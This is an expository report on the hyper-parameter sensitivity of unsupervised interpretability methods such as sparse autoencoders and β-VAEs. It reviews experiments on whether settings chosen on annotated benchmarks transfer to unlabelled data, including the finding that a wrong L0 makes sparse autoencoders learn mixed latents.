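# Hyper-parameter sensitivity of unsupervised interpretability methods, and whether settings tuned on annotated benchmarks carry over to unlabelled data

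## What unsupervised interpretability methods do, and how their settings are chosen

Researchers use unsupervised interpretability methods to study what a neural network represents internally without specifying in advance what to look for. A network turns each input, such as an image or a word in its context, into long vectors of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Researchers try to break these activations into pieces that a person can understand, such as a direction that tracks whether a text is in French or a cluster of image fragments that all show wheels. Searching for such pieces without concept labels is called concept discovery.

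Users of any unsupervised interpretability method must choose some settings before running it, such as how many concepts it should return and how many can be present in one input. Researchers often defend their choices with results on annotated benchmarks, which are data sets or synthetic models whose true concepts they know. Other people then run the method on unannotated data, because that is where an unsupervised method is useful. Experiments are needed to determine whether settings that did well on the benchmark also do well on the new data.

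The main alternative is to supply the concepts by hand. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe the usual method in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. A user collects examples and counter-examples of a concept, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and uses the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary to represent the concept. This works only for concepts that the user has thought of and has the resources to label.

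### From an activation to a named concept

According to a common hypothesis, a language model's activation is a sum of directions that stand for concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) illustrates this with the word "Canada", whose activation would be a sum of directions for concepts such as "country", "North America" and "noun". To recover the directions, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, picks a layer, and records the activation at every token (a word or a fragment of one). With n tokens and p numbers per activation, this gives a matrix A of n rows and p columns, in which "Canada" is one row.

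Next comes the decomposition. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that many methods solve versions of one problem. They look for a matrix V, whose k columns are concept directions, and a matrix U, which holds the amount of each concept in each input, such that

$$A \approx UV^{\top}.$$

The methods place different constraints on U and V. K-means clustering assigns each input to exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the concept directions perpendicular to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries, so concepts can add up but not cancel. A sparse autoencoder computes U with a neural network and limits how many of its entries are nonzero.

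The row for "Canada" might now be zero almost everywhere, with positive values for units 812 and 4,051. These values don't show what the units represent, so the researcher looks up the inputs on which unit 812 is most active and, if they are "Norway", "Peru" and "Kenya", names the unit "country". For image models, the researcher looks at the image crops that score highest. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, note that concepts learned without annotations come without names, so users have to interpret them. People are not very reliable at this, and Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, warn that human checking of unsupervised results is prone to bias and to seeing patterns that do not exist.

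### Four families of method

A disentangling autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and to rebuild the image from that code, in the hope that each number in the code will track one property, such as an object's colour or position. It differs from the other families in that it does not take apart the activations of an existing model: the code it learns is itself the thing people interpret. The standard example is the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). As Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, set it out, training maximises

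$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

averaged over images x. The expectation is high when the code z allows a good reconstruction. The divergence D_KL measures how far the codes for an image depart from a fixed distribution p(z) whose dimensions are independent. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE, and larger values of β restrict how much information the code can carry.

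A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activations from a few active units drawn from a large dictionary. It encodes an activation x as a vector a, decodes a into an approximation x̂, and adjusts its weights to lower a loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write the three steps as

$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

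$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p.$$

Each entry of a is a latent. The function σ sets most entries to zero, the columns of W_dec are the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction, and the b terms are offsets. In the loss, L_s penalises having many latents active (some designs omit it), L_p revives latents that have stopped firing, and the two λ coefficients set the weight of each penalty. The width of an SAE is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents active per input. TopK and BatchTopK designs fix L0 directly by keeping only the strongest latents, while others adjust it through λ_s. The researcher chooses the width, so it gives no information about the model under study. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes width from the number of features in the model,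 which is unknown.

Other methods cluster or factorise the activations of parts of images and texts. Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE; Ghorbani et al., 2019) cuts images of one class into segments, passes the segments through the network and runs k-means on the resulting activations. Each cluster centre serves as a concept. Two successors, ICE and CRAFT, use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of k-means. Versions for text use parts of sentences instead of image segments. The user has to choose the number of clusters or components, and usually also how to cut up the inputs.

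Blind-spot discovery looks for groups of images on which a classifier fails. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define a blind spot of a classifier f as a coherent set Ψ of images, drawn from a data set D, on which f does much worse than on the rest:

$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi)$$

for some performance measure p, such as recall. "Coherent" means that a single human-understandable concept unites the images. A discovery method takes f and D and returns a ranked list of candidate groups, which people then inspect and describe. D does carry class labels here, so the method has access to the classifier's errors. What it lacks is labels for concepts like "zebras with people". Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, compresses the classifier's activations to two dimensions, appends the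 classifier's confidence multiplied by a weight w, and clusters the result. An earlier method called Domino keeps 128 dimensions. Both w and the number of dimensions are settings.

### Settings, parameters and seeds

A hyper-parameter, or setting, is a value someone fixes before the run, whereas parameters are values the method learns during the run. For an SAE, the width, the target L0 and the λ coefficients are settings, and the W matrices and offsets are parameters. For k-means, k is a setting and the cluster centres are parameters.

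A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. There is no reason in principle to prefer one seed to another. But Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that the same SAE can recover very different concepts from the same data when only the seed changes. An experiment that compares two settings with one run each therefore cannot separate the effect of the setting from chance.

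### Why held-out data does not settle the choice

In supervised learning, researchers routinely choose settings by holding out some labelled examples, training one model per candidate setting, and keeping the setting whose model makes the fewest errors on those examples. This works because the held-out error estimates the user's target, which is accuracy on new data. Chang and colleagues count the lack of such a target among the primary challenges of unsupervised learning, because it complicates both comparing models and choosing hyper-parameters.

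A researcher can still train an SAE on some activations and measure its reconstruction error on others. Chang and colleagues add that some unsupervised methods do not allow even this, because they have no way to place a new data point in a finished result. But the goal is to find units that correspond to concepts, and an SAE can have low reconstruction error without finding them.

Reconstruction error shrinks as a method is given more capacity. PCA with as many components as the activation has dimensions reconstructs everything perfectly but explains nothing, so a search that minimises error alone picks the largest capacity in its range.

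A deeper problem is that different concepts can fit the same data equally well. Squires and Ravikumar give an example in which a feature takes the values u and v, each half the time. In the first account, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. In the second, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three, while concept b occurs the rest of the time and always produces v. Both accounts predict u and v at equal rates, so no amount of held-out data can distinguish them. But they lead to different interpretations of the same observation, because someone who sees v should be certain of d under the first account and consider a and b equally likely under the second.

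A better fit can even come from incorrect latents. On synthetic activations with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when an SAE is allowed too few active latents, it reconstructs the activations better with latents that mix features together than with the correct ones.

### How researchers choose in practice

Researchers cannot use the loss to choose between settings, so they copy a default, tune on an annotated benchmark, or rely on a label-free score, which measures quality without annotations. Many combine these approaches.

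Copying existing settings takes the least effort. *ConSim* (2025), which tests how well concept explanations help someone predict a model's behaviour, uses a standard software library's NMF and PCA routines with default values for every parameter except the number of concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) combines copying with a search. It borrows the set-up of an influential 2023 SAE study by Bricken and colleagues, fixes the width with an expansion factor of 4, and then searches over five learning rates and five sparsity coefficients for low reconstruction error on held-out images. Selecting for low reconstruction error has the weakness just described, since a weaker sparsity penalty generally makes reconstruction easier.

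*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which adds an extra sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs, chooses settings more carefully without labels. For each configuration, it keeps the penalty strength with the highest score for monosemanticity (how far each latent responds to a single thing), provided that reconstruction is no worse than without the penalty. It uses labels only afterwards, as an independent check. But someone still has to pick the label-free score, and such scores can disagree. When Fel and colleagues compared methods on the image classifier ResNet50, PCA reconstructed activations best, followed by NMF and then k-means. The ranking was reversed when they measured how stable the concepts were across subsets of the data.

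Annotated benchmarks come closer to the goal. For SAEs, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEBench as the standard collection. One of its tests, sparse probing, checks whether a few latents are enough to predict a labelled concept. The tester records which latents are active on texts labelled, for example, French or not French, and selects the one or few that best separate the two groups. The tester then fits a simple classifier to those latents alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the concept has its own latent. If the classifier needs hundreds of latents to be accurate, the concept is spread across the SAE's dictionary. The test covers only labelled concepts, so latents that track anything else don't improve the score.

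Locatello and colleagues argue that research on unsupervised methods should not involve tuning settings on labels from the user's own data. If those labels exist, the user could train on them, so the fair comparison is with methods that do. The researchers also reject trying a fixed list of settings and reporting that one of them, with a particular seed, scored well. This shows that a good model exists but doesn't help anyone find it. The remaining option is transfer, which means choosing the setting on labelled data and then using it on unlabelled data.

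### Sensitivity and regret

Two quantities make it possible to say how much is at stake. Let S(h, D) be a quality score, higher being better, that a method earns with setting h on data D, averaged over seeds. Sensitivity is the spread of this score over the plausible settings. Taking the range as the measure of spread,

$$\mathrm{sensitivity}(D) = \max_h S(h, D) - \min_h S(h, D).$$

The result depends on which settings count as plausible, so a sensitivity figure means little without the list of settings behind it. Now write B for the benchmark, T for the target data, and h*_B and h*_T for the settings that score best on each. Regret is what the user loses by transferring:

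$$\mathrm{regret}(B \to T) = S(h^*_T, T) - S(h^*_B, T).$$

Here is an example with two settings. All the scores are invented.

| Setting | Score on benchmark B (invented) | Score on target T (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 concepts | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100 concepts | 0.60 | 0.70 |

On the benchmark, 20 concepts is the best setting. On the target, that setting scores 0.55, while the best setting scores 0.70, so the regret is 0.15. Sensitivity is 0.20 on the benchmark and 0.15 on the target. Regret cannot exceed sensitivity on the target, as long as both best settings are among those tested, so a method with low sensitivity there can have its settings transferred with little regret. High sensitivity does not by itself show that transfer fails, because regret would still have been zero if 20 concepts had also been best on the target.

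The closest published precedent comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) take the average score when each environment gets its own best setting and subtract the average score of the single setting that does best across all environments. They call the difference sensitivity, though it is an average regret, meaning the average score lost per environment by using one setting everywhere. They average over random seeds before comparing settings, and rescale the scores so that environments with large rewards do not dominate.

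Both quantities depend on the choice of S. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAEs to represent texts in order to estimate a causal effect. Among settings from 8 to 64 active latents, smaller values generally gave lower error in the estimate, while larger values improved coverage, which is how often the stated interval contains the true effect. The best setting depends on whether the user cares more about error or coverage.

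A more basic obstacle is that S compares a method's output with the true concepts, which nobody has for the target data. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward can be observed in every environment. A real user therefore cannot fill in the right-hand column of the table, and without it neither the regret nor the target's sensitivity can be calculated. Researchers who want to measure regret have to use a second annotated data set as a stand-in for the target. They choose the setting without looking at its labels, then use the labels only to score the result.

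## Disentangled representations: the first large test of transferred settings

Researchers first tested transferred settings on a large scale with disentangling autoencoders, in studies from 2019 and 2020. The models are small and most of the images were rendered, so researchers could train thousands of models and knew the true concepts behind every image. These experiments are old for machine learning, but they made the right comparison, between a setting chosen on labelled data and a guess.

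### What the regularisation strength does

Researchers make a benchmark for disentanglement by writing a program that picks values for a few factors of variation and draws an image from them. In dSprites, the most common benchmark, each image shows a heart, an ellipse or a square. The five factors are the object's shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The autoencoder receives only the images. If its code is disentangled, moving the object sideways changes only one number in the code.

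The β-VAE tries to achieve this through the weight β on the divergence term in its objective. Averaged over images, that term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The mutual information I(x; z) is the amount of information the code carries about the image. The other part measures how far the codes of all images, pooled together, depart from a distribution with independent dimensions. A larger β therefore limits the information in the code and pushes its dimensions towards independence. A β that is too small does little to separate the factors, while one that is too large makes the model start to drop factors, most likely those that alter few pixels, because leaving them out adds little to the reconstruction error.

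Other methods use different penalties, but each still has one main strength that the user must set. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise only the dependence between code dimensions, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise their covariances, and AnnealedVAE gradually loosens the limit on information during training.

A stronger penalty does not always have the intended effect. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each dimension. The penalty acts on codes sampled from the distribution these define, but people normally use the mean. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) found that stronger regularisation in β-VAE and β-TCVAE made the sampled dimensions less correlated but the means more correlated.

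### Why every method needs assumptions

The same paper contains a theorem on what an unsupervised method cannot do. Suppose there are at least two factors g, and they are independent, so that their density is a product p(g) = ∏ p(gᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(g) has exactly the same distribution as g, and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i(g)}{\partial g_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

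almost everywhere. In words, someone can re-describe the data with new coordinates that look just like the old ones statistically, while every new coordinate mixes all the true factors.

Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let g₁ be an object's horizontal position and g₂ its size, both independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(g_1, g_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2}{2}\right),$$

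which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so r₁ and r₂ are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. But if the object moves one unit to the right, r₁ and r₂ both rise by about 0.71. A decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing the image will produce the same images, equally often, as one that uses position and size directly. Both models therefore fit the data equally well, however many images the researcher collects.

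Locatello and colleagues extend this to non-Gaussian factors by converting each factor to a uniform variable and then to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back. This is a continuous version of the problem that Squires and Ravikumar illustrate with their two accounts of one feature.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data, but a method may still succeed on real images, because they may have structure it can exploit. To do so, it needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for one set of axes over the others. This bias can come from, for example, the network's architecture, the form of the penalty or its strength. A bias that favours the right axes on dSprites may favour the wrong ones on photographs of cars. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, so it has to be measured by experiment.

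### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, covering six methods at six strengths with 50 seeds on seven data sets. For the β-VAE, the strengths were β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16. Everything else stayed fixed, including the architecture, the optimiser and the code length of ten numbers. Four of the data sets were versions of dSprites: the original, one with coloured shapes, one with a noisy background, and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. The others were Cars3D (car models), Shapes3D (simple solids in a room) and SmallNORB (toys).

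They scored each model with six metrics that use the true factors. One of these, the mutual information gap (MIG), finds the two code dimensions that reveal most about a factor and subtracts the lower amount from the higher:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k}; g_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(z_j; g_k)}{H(g_k)}.$$

Here K is the number of factors, j_k is the dimension that reveals most about factor k, and H(g_k) is the factor's entropy. Dividing by the entropy puts all factors on the same scale. A code that gives each factor its own dimension scores 1. The rotated code in the Gaussian example scores 0, because r₁ and r₂ reveal equally much about position. Another metric, DCI Disentanglement, uses classifiers trained to predict the factors from the code and measures whether each dimension is important for predicting only one factor.

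The researchers then tested how well the method and the strength predicted the scores. On average over data sets and metrics, the method alone explained 37% of the variance, and the method and strength together explained 59%. The researchers attribute the remaining 41% to the seed. In many cases, a run with a bad strength scored higher than one with a good strength because of a lucky seed.

These averages conceal large differences. For DCI Disentanglement, the shares were as follows, with the last column obtained by subtraction.

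| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 77% | 23% |
| Color-dSprites | 39% | 80% | 20% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 21% | 42% | 58% |
| Scream-dSprites | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 69% | 31% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 78% | 22% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 89% | 11% |

On Shapes3D, adding the strength raises the explained share from 21% to 78%. On SmallNORB, the choice of method accounts for most of the explained share. The share also depends on the metric. On Cars3D, the method and strength explain 69% of the variation in DCI Disentanglement but only 4% of the variation in the BetaVAE score, a metric based on guessing which factor was held fixed.

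A share of variance also differs from sensitivity as defined earlier. If all scores lie close together, the seed can explain nearly all of their variance while making little difference to the user. The shares also depend on which methods and strengths are in the pool. For example, one method that does badly throughout a data set will raise the share explained by the choice of method on that data set.

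Locatello and colleagues found no rule of thumb for choosing the strength. Even when they took the median over 50 seeds, the best strength varied with the data set and the metric. They also checked whether they could identify good models using quantities that don't require labels. These were the reconstruction error, the divergence term, the full VAE objective and an estimate of the dependence between code dimensions. Some of these correlated with some metrics on some data sets, but they found no pattern that a user could rely on.

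### A chosen setting against a random one

That left transfer, which Locatello and colleagues simulated 10,000 times. Each trial went like this:

1. Draw one of the 50 seeds, one metric and one data set at random.
2. Among the models trained with that seed on that data set, find the one with the highest score and note its setting, meaning its method and strength.
3. Move to a test condition: the same data set or a different one, and the same metric or a different one.
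4. Take a model trained there with the chosen setting and a randomly drawn seed, and compare its score with that of a randomly selected model.
5. Count a success if the chosen setting wins or ties.

If the first data set held no useful information about the second, the success rate would be about 50%. The figures differ slightly between the 2019 conference paper and the 2020 journal version, for which Locatello and colleagues added a seventh metric and an eighth data set, made of real photographs of a robotic arm.

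| Test condition | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same metric | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same metric | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different metric | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The top row is the ceiling, because it shows how a user would do with labels for the right data set and the right metric. Even that user would lose to a random pick about one time in five, since the new seed can be unlucky. The 2019 ceiling is 30.7 percentage points above the 50% baseline. A setting from another data set keeps 9.3 of those points, or about 30%. If both the data set and the metric differ, the setting keeps 4.9 points, or about 16%.

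The last condition is arguably the closest to practice. Someone who studies unlabelled data rarely knows which metric captures what they need, and the metrics can disagree about which of two models to choose. The journal version includes two models that look about equally disentangled to the eye. The first scores higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI Disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

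### What a win rate shows and hides

A win rate measures how often the transferred setting does at least as well as a random one, but not the size of the gains and losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transferred setting beats the random one by 0.02 in six trials out of ten and loses by 0.28 in the other four. Its win rate is 60%, but on average it does 0.10 worse.

A win rate also doesn't measure regret, which is how much worse the transferred setting scores than the target's own best setting. When scores vary a lot between random seeds, even the best setting loses many comparisons between single runs, so a win rate of 59.3% is compatible with either small or large regret.

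The figure also averages over very different pairs of data sets. Settings that did well on dSprites consistently did well on Color-dSprites too, on every metric. Locatello and colleagues found no such consistency between other pairs. Seven data sets give 42 source-target pairs, and only two of those match dSprites with Color-dSprites. The 59.3% is therefore likely to be too low for a target that closely resembles the benchmark and too high for one that doesn't.

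The test's design works against transfer because it selects a setting from one run per candidate, so the winner may just have had a lucky seed. A user who averaged several runs per candidate would probably do better. Lucky seeds cannot explain the whole result, though, because the comparisons between pairs of data sets used medians over all 50 seeds, and transfer was still consistent only between dSprites and its coloured version.

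Locatello and colleagues conclude that transfer does not seem to work, because nobody can tell good seeds from bad ones on the target data without labels. But choosing a setting and choosing a seed are separate problems. A setting could be a good choice for the target even if the quality of each run still depended heavily on the seed. Their evidence for this dependence on the seed is very strong, but their evidence against transferring settings is weaker, since it comes from seven data sets, four of which are variants of one. They acknowledge that they varied only the penalty strength within each method, and that their images had few, independent factors, which is seldom true of real data.

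### From simulation to photographs

Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) tested transfer under much more favourable conditions in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They built a closed platform in which a robotic arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras. They varied seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the background colour, the camera height, and two joints of the arm. They photographed every combination, which gave just over a million images, and then rendered the same combinations twice, once as realistically as they could and once in a simple style. In the resulting collection, MPI3D, the benchmark and the target therefore share all their factors and differ only in how the images look.

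They trained the same six methods at five strengths with three seeds on each version, 270 models in all. They first applied encoders trained on renderings directly to photographs, with poor results. Models trained on the simple renderings could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Those trained on the realistic renderings usually got the background, the arm's pose and the camera height right, but often got the object wrong.

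Then they transferred only the settings. They picked the method and strength that did best in simulation and compared models trained that way on photographs against randomly chosen models. The models with transferred settings did better 72% of the time when the settings came from the realistic renderings, and 78% of the time when they came from the simple ones. The selection metric and the test metric were both drawn at random, so the nearest figures in the earlier study are the 54.9% and 59.3% for a different data set.

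The most likely reason for the gap is that the two sides of the test were similar. This explanation fits the earlier finding that settings transferred between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which also share their factors and differ in appearance. If it is right, a user should look for a benchmark with the same kind of concepts as the target and give less weight to whether it looks realistic. But the evidence comes from only one physical scene with three seeds per setting, and the six-point lead of the simple renderings, which Gondal and colleagues find surprising, may be due to chance. The test also selects method and strength together. If one method is bad on all three versions, avoiding it is enough to beat many random alternatives, so the win rate would be high even if the best strength did not transfer at all.

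*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) uses a harder scene, in which a robot finger pushes a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The finger sometimes hides the cube, and their positions are correlated because the two cannot occupy the same space. The dataset has one million simulated images and 1,809 annotated photographs.

The standard network architecture from the benchmarks, which Locatello and colleagues had used throughout their study, did not produce a single model that captured all seven factors in the new data. The cube's rotation and the position of the finger's lowest joint were the hardest to capture, probably because they change so few pixels. Architecture rarely appears in lists of hyper-parameters to tune, but here the researchers had to design a much deeper network.

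With the new network, Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, covering 108 configurations with ten seeds each. Half of the models had no supervision and stayed entangled whatever their settings. The other half trained on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. Of these, 29% reached a DCI score above 99%, and their reconstruction loss tracked their disentanglement well enough to choose among them without labels. A little information about how images relate thus made it possible to select models using quantities that had been unreliable before.

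They also tested whether disentangled codes remain useful on photographs. They trained predictors to recover the true factors from codes of simulated images, then applied these predictors to codes of photographs without adapting the encoder. A model's degree of disentanglement hardly predicted its error on the photographs. Adding noise to the input images during training mattered much more. With noise, the predictors located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5% along each axis.

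This experiment transfers trained encoders, whereas this report defines transfer in terms of settings, but it still shows that a setting can matter on the target data and have no effect on the benchmark. Input noise made no difference when the test images came from the encoder's own training distribution, so a search on simulated images alone would have shown no benefit from it and might well have switched it off. The researchers had included the noise because earlier work suggested it helps networks cope with unfamiliar inputs, and they had shaped part of it by eye to resemble the lighting in the photographs. They learned something about this setting by looking at the target data that they could not have learned from labels on the simulated images.

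### What later work found

Later results mostly agree that the seed affects scores. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the DCI score of a β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds. Other combinations of method and dataset varied less. FactorVAE on Shapes3D, for example, had a standard deviation of only 0.031. The number of runs a comparison needs therefore depends on the method and the data, and researchers can't assume that a method that is stable on one benchmark will be stable on another.

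Some of the variation may arise early in training. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) sorts 25 runs of a newer kind of model into two groups, and 100 separate fits of the clustering model all gave the same grouping. Runs that were more disentangled early on also tended to finish more disentangled. On a benchmark, a researcher could save computing time by abandoning bad runs early. This does not help on unlabelled data, because measuring disentanglement early takes the same labels as measuring it at the end.

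Some recent work still reports results from selected seeds. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trains every model with ten seeds and then, for each family of models, reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper describes this as a best-case protocol and lists it as a limitation.

Newer methods score higher on the old benchmarks, but the ranking of methods still changes with the data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares eight methods on three data sets. InfoGAN-CR, which learns by generating images instead of reconstructing them, comes last on Cars3D with a FactorVAE score of 0.411, while the FactorVAE method scores 0.906. On MPI3D, InfoGAN-CR scores 0.439 and the FactorVAE method scores 0.152. These gaps are many times larger than the spread over seeds, so choosing between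 the two methods by their Cars3D scores would have meant using the lower-scoring method on MPI3D.

Trained representations sometimes transfer better than the photograph experiments suggest. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) applied encoders trained on coloured dSprites images to Shapes3D and could still recover the dominant factors, floor and wall colour, even from a single code dimension and without further training. It found that disentanglement survives best when the source and target share factors, though some factors, such as orientation, remained hard to recover. dSprites and Shapes3D are both synthetic, and the result concerns trained encoders, so it only indirectly supports the idea that shared factors also help settings to transfer.

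Outside image benchmarks, researchers often don't know the true factors. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) studies systems that suggest films or products, for which nobody knows the factors behind users' tastes. It tunes every model, including the length of its code, for recommendation quality, and averages over five seeds. This target is clear and needs no concept labels, but the best setting for recommending may not be the best for finding concepts.

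Much of the follow-up work has tried to avoid the need for transfer. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of a data set were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven benchmarks. Other researchers choose settings by how well runs with different seeds agree. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses this approach to set its models' learning rate and sparsity level, but still calls unsupervised model selection "a notoriously difficult problem".

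## Sparsity in sparse autoencoders

In the experiments on disentangling autoencoders, no penalty strength was best everywhere. The closest equivalent to penalty strength in an SAE is L0, the average number of latents active per input. Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a matter of preference, because lowering it shortens the description of each input but worsens the reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, which depends on the model and text being studied, and that an SAE trained with any other value learns wrong latents. If they are right, copying an L0 from another project can make an SAE learn the wrong concepts.

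### Five features and a slightly low L0

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso begin with synthetic activations. Each feature is a direction perpendicular to all the others. Each input contains some of the features, and its activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a random strength. The true L0 is the average number of features present per input.

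The smallest model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Feature f₀ tends to appear with each of f₁ to f₄, which are uncorrelated with one another. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest latent activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 can be a fraction. With L0 at 2, every latent matched one true feature. With L0 at 1.8, the latents for f₁ to f₄ each included part of f₀ but no part of one another. This second SAE started from the correct solution, so training must have moved it away.

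The researchers then reversed the correlation, so that f₀ tended to be absent when one of the other features was present. The same four latents each contained a negative amount of f₀. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

The positive pieces arise because, at an L0 of 1.8, the SAE sometimes has to leave the latent for f₀ off even when f₀ is present. If f₀ often accompanies f₁, adding a little of f₀ to the latent for f₁ restores some of the missing f₀. The negative pieces probably come from the SAE's offset, a fixed vector that it adds to every reconstruction, which can include an average amount of f₀. If f₀ is less likely than usual when f₁ is present, the latent for f₁ can subtract some of that average.

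Negative correlations are common in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect, but did not test, that such mixtures explain some of the disappointing results of steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

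A small error in L0 did serious damage. Mixing increased as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features.

### Fifty features, with L0 too low and too high

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature is present in about a third of inputs and the rarest in 5%. With the SAE's L0 also at 11, it recovered all 50 features. With its L0 at 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With its L0 at 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features.

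When L0 is too low, mixed latents reconstruct the activations better than correct ones, so training pushes all latents towards mixtures. When L0 is too high, many different sets of latents can reconstruct the activations well, so training does not favour the correct set.

Setting L0 too high can also cause problems. The web post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. An SAE with an L0 of 6 learned slightly distorted latents, and at an L0 of 8 most latents were completely wrong. Rare features were affected most when L0 was too high, and common features when it was too low.

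### Why wrong latents give a lower error

In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. The trained SAE also had the lower error when L0 was only one too low. In the 20-feature model, the SAE trained at an L0 of 4 had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct SAE limited to that L0.

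A worked example from the paper shows how this happens with two features. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular, with strength 1 whenever they are present. In 40% of inputs f₁ is alone, in 40% both are present, and in 20% neither is. The SAE may use only one latent per input. If that latent is exactly f₁, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses f₂ entirely in the second, which gives a squared error of 1 there. The average error is

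$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

Now let the latent point along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ instead. It is a little wrong when f₁ is alone and nearly right when both are present, so the average error becomes

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154.$$

The mixed latent has less than half the error of the correct one. This example is extreme because f₂ never appears alone, but a theorem in the paper covers any number of features. Whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, the correct latents are not even a local minimum of the error, so some small change to them will lower it.

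The proof tilts the latent for feature i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. Some inputs contain both features but leave the latent for j switched off, and on these the tilt lowers the error roughly in proportion to ε. On other inputs it raises the error only in proportion to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. Writing A for the inputs that benefit, and mᵢ and mⱼ for the strengths of the two features, the slope of the average error at ε = 0 is

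$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0.$$

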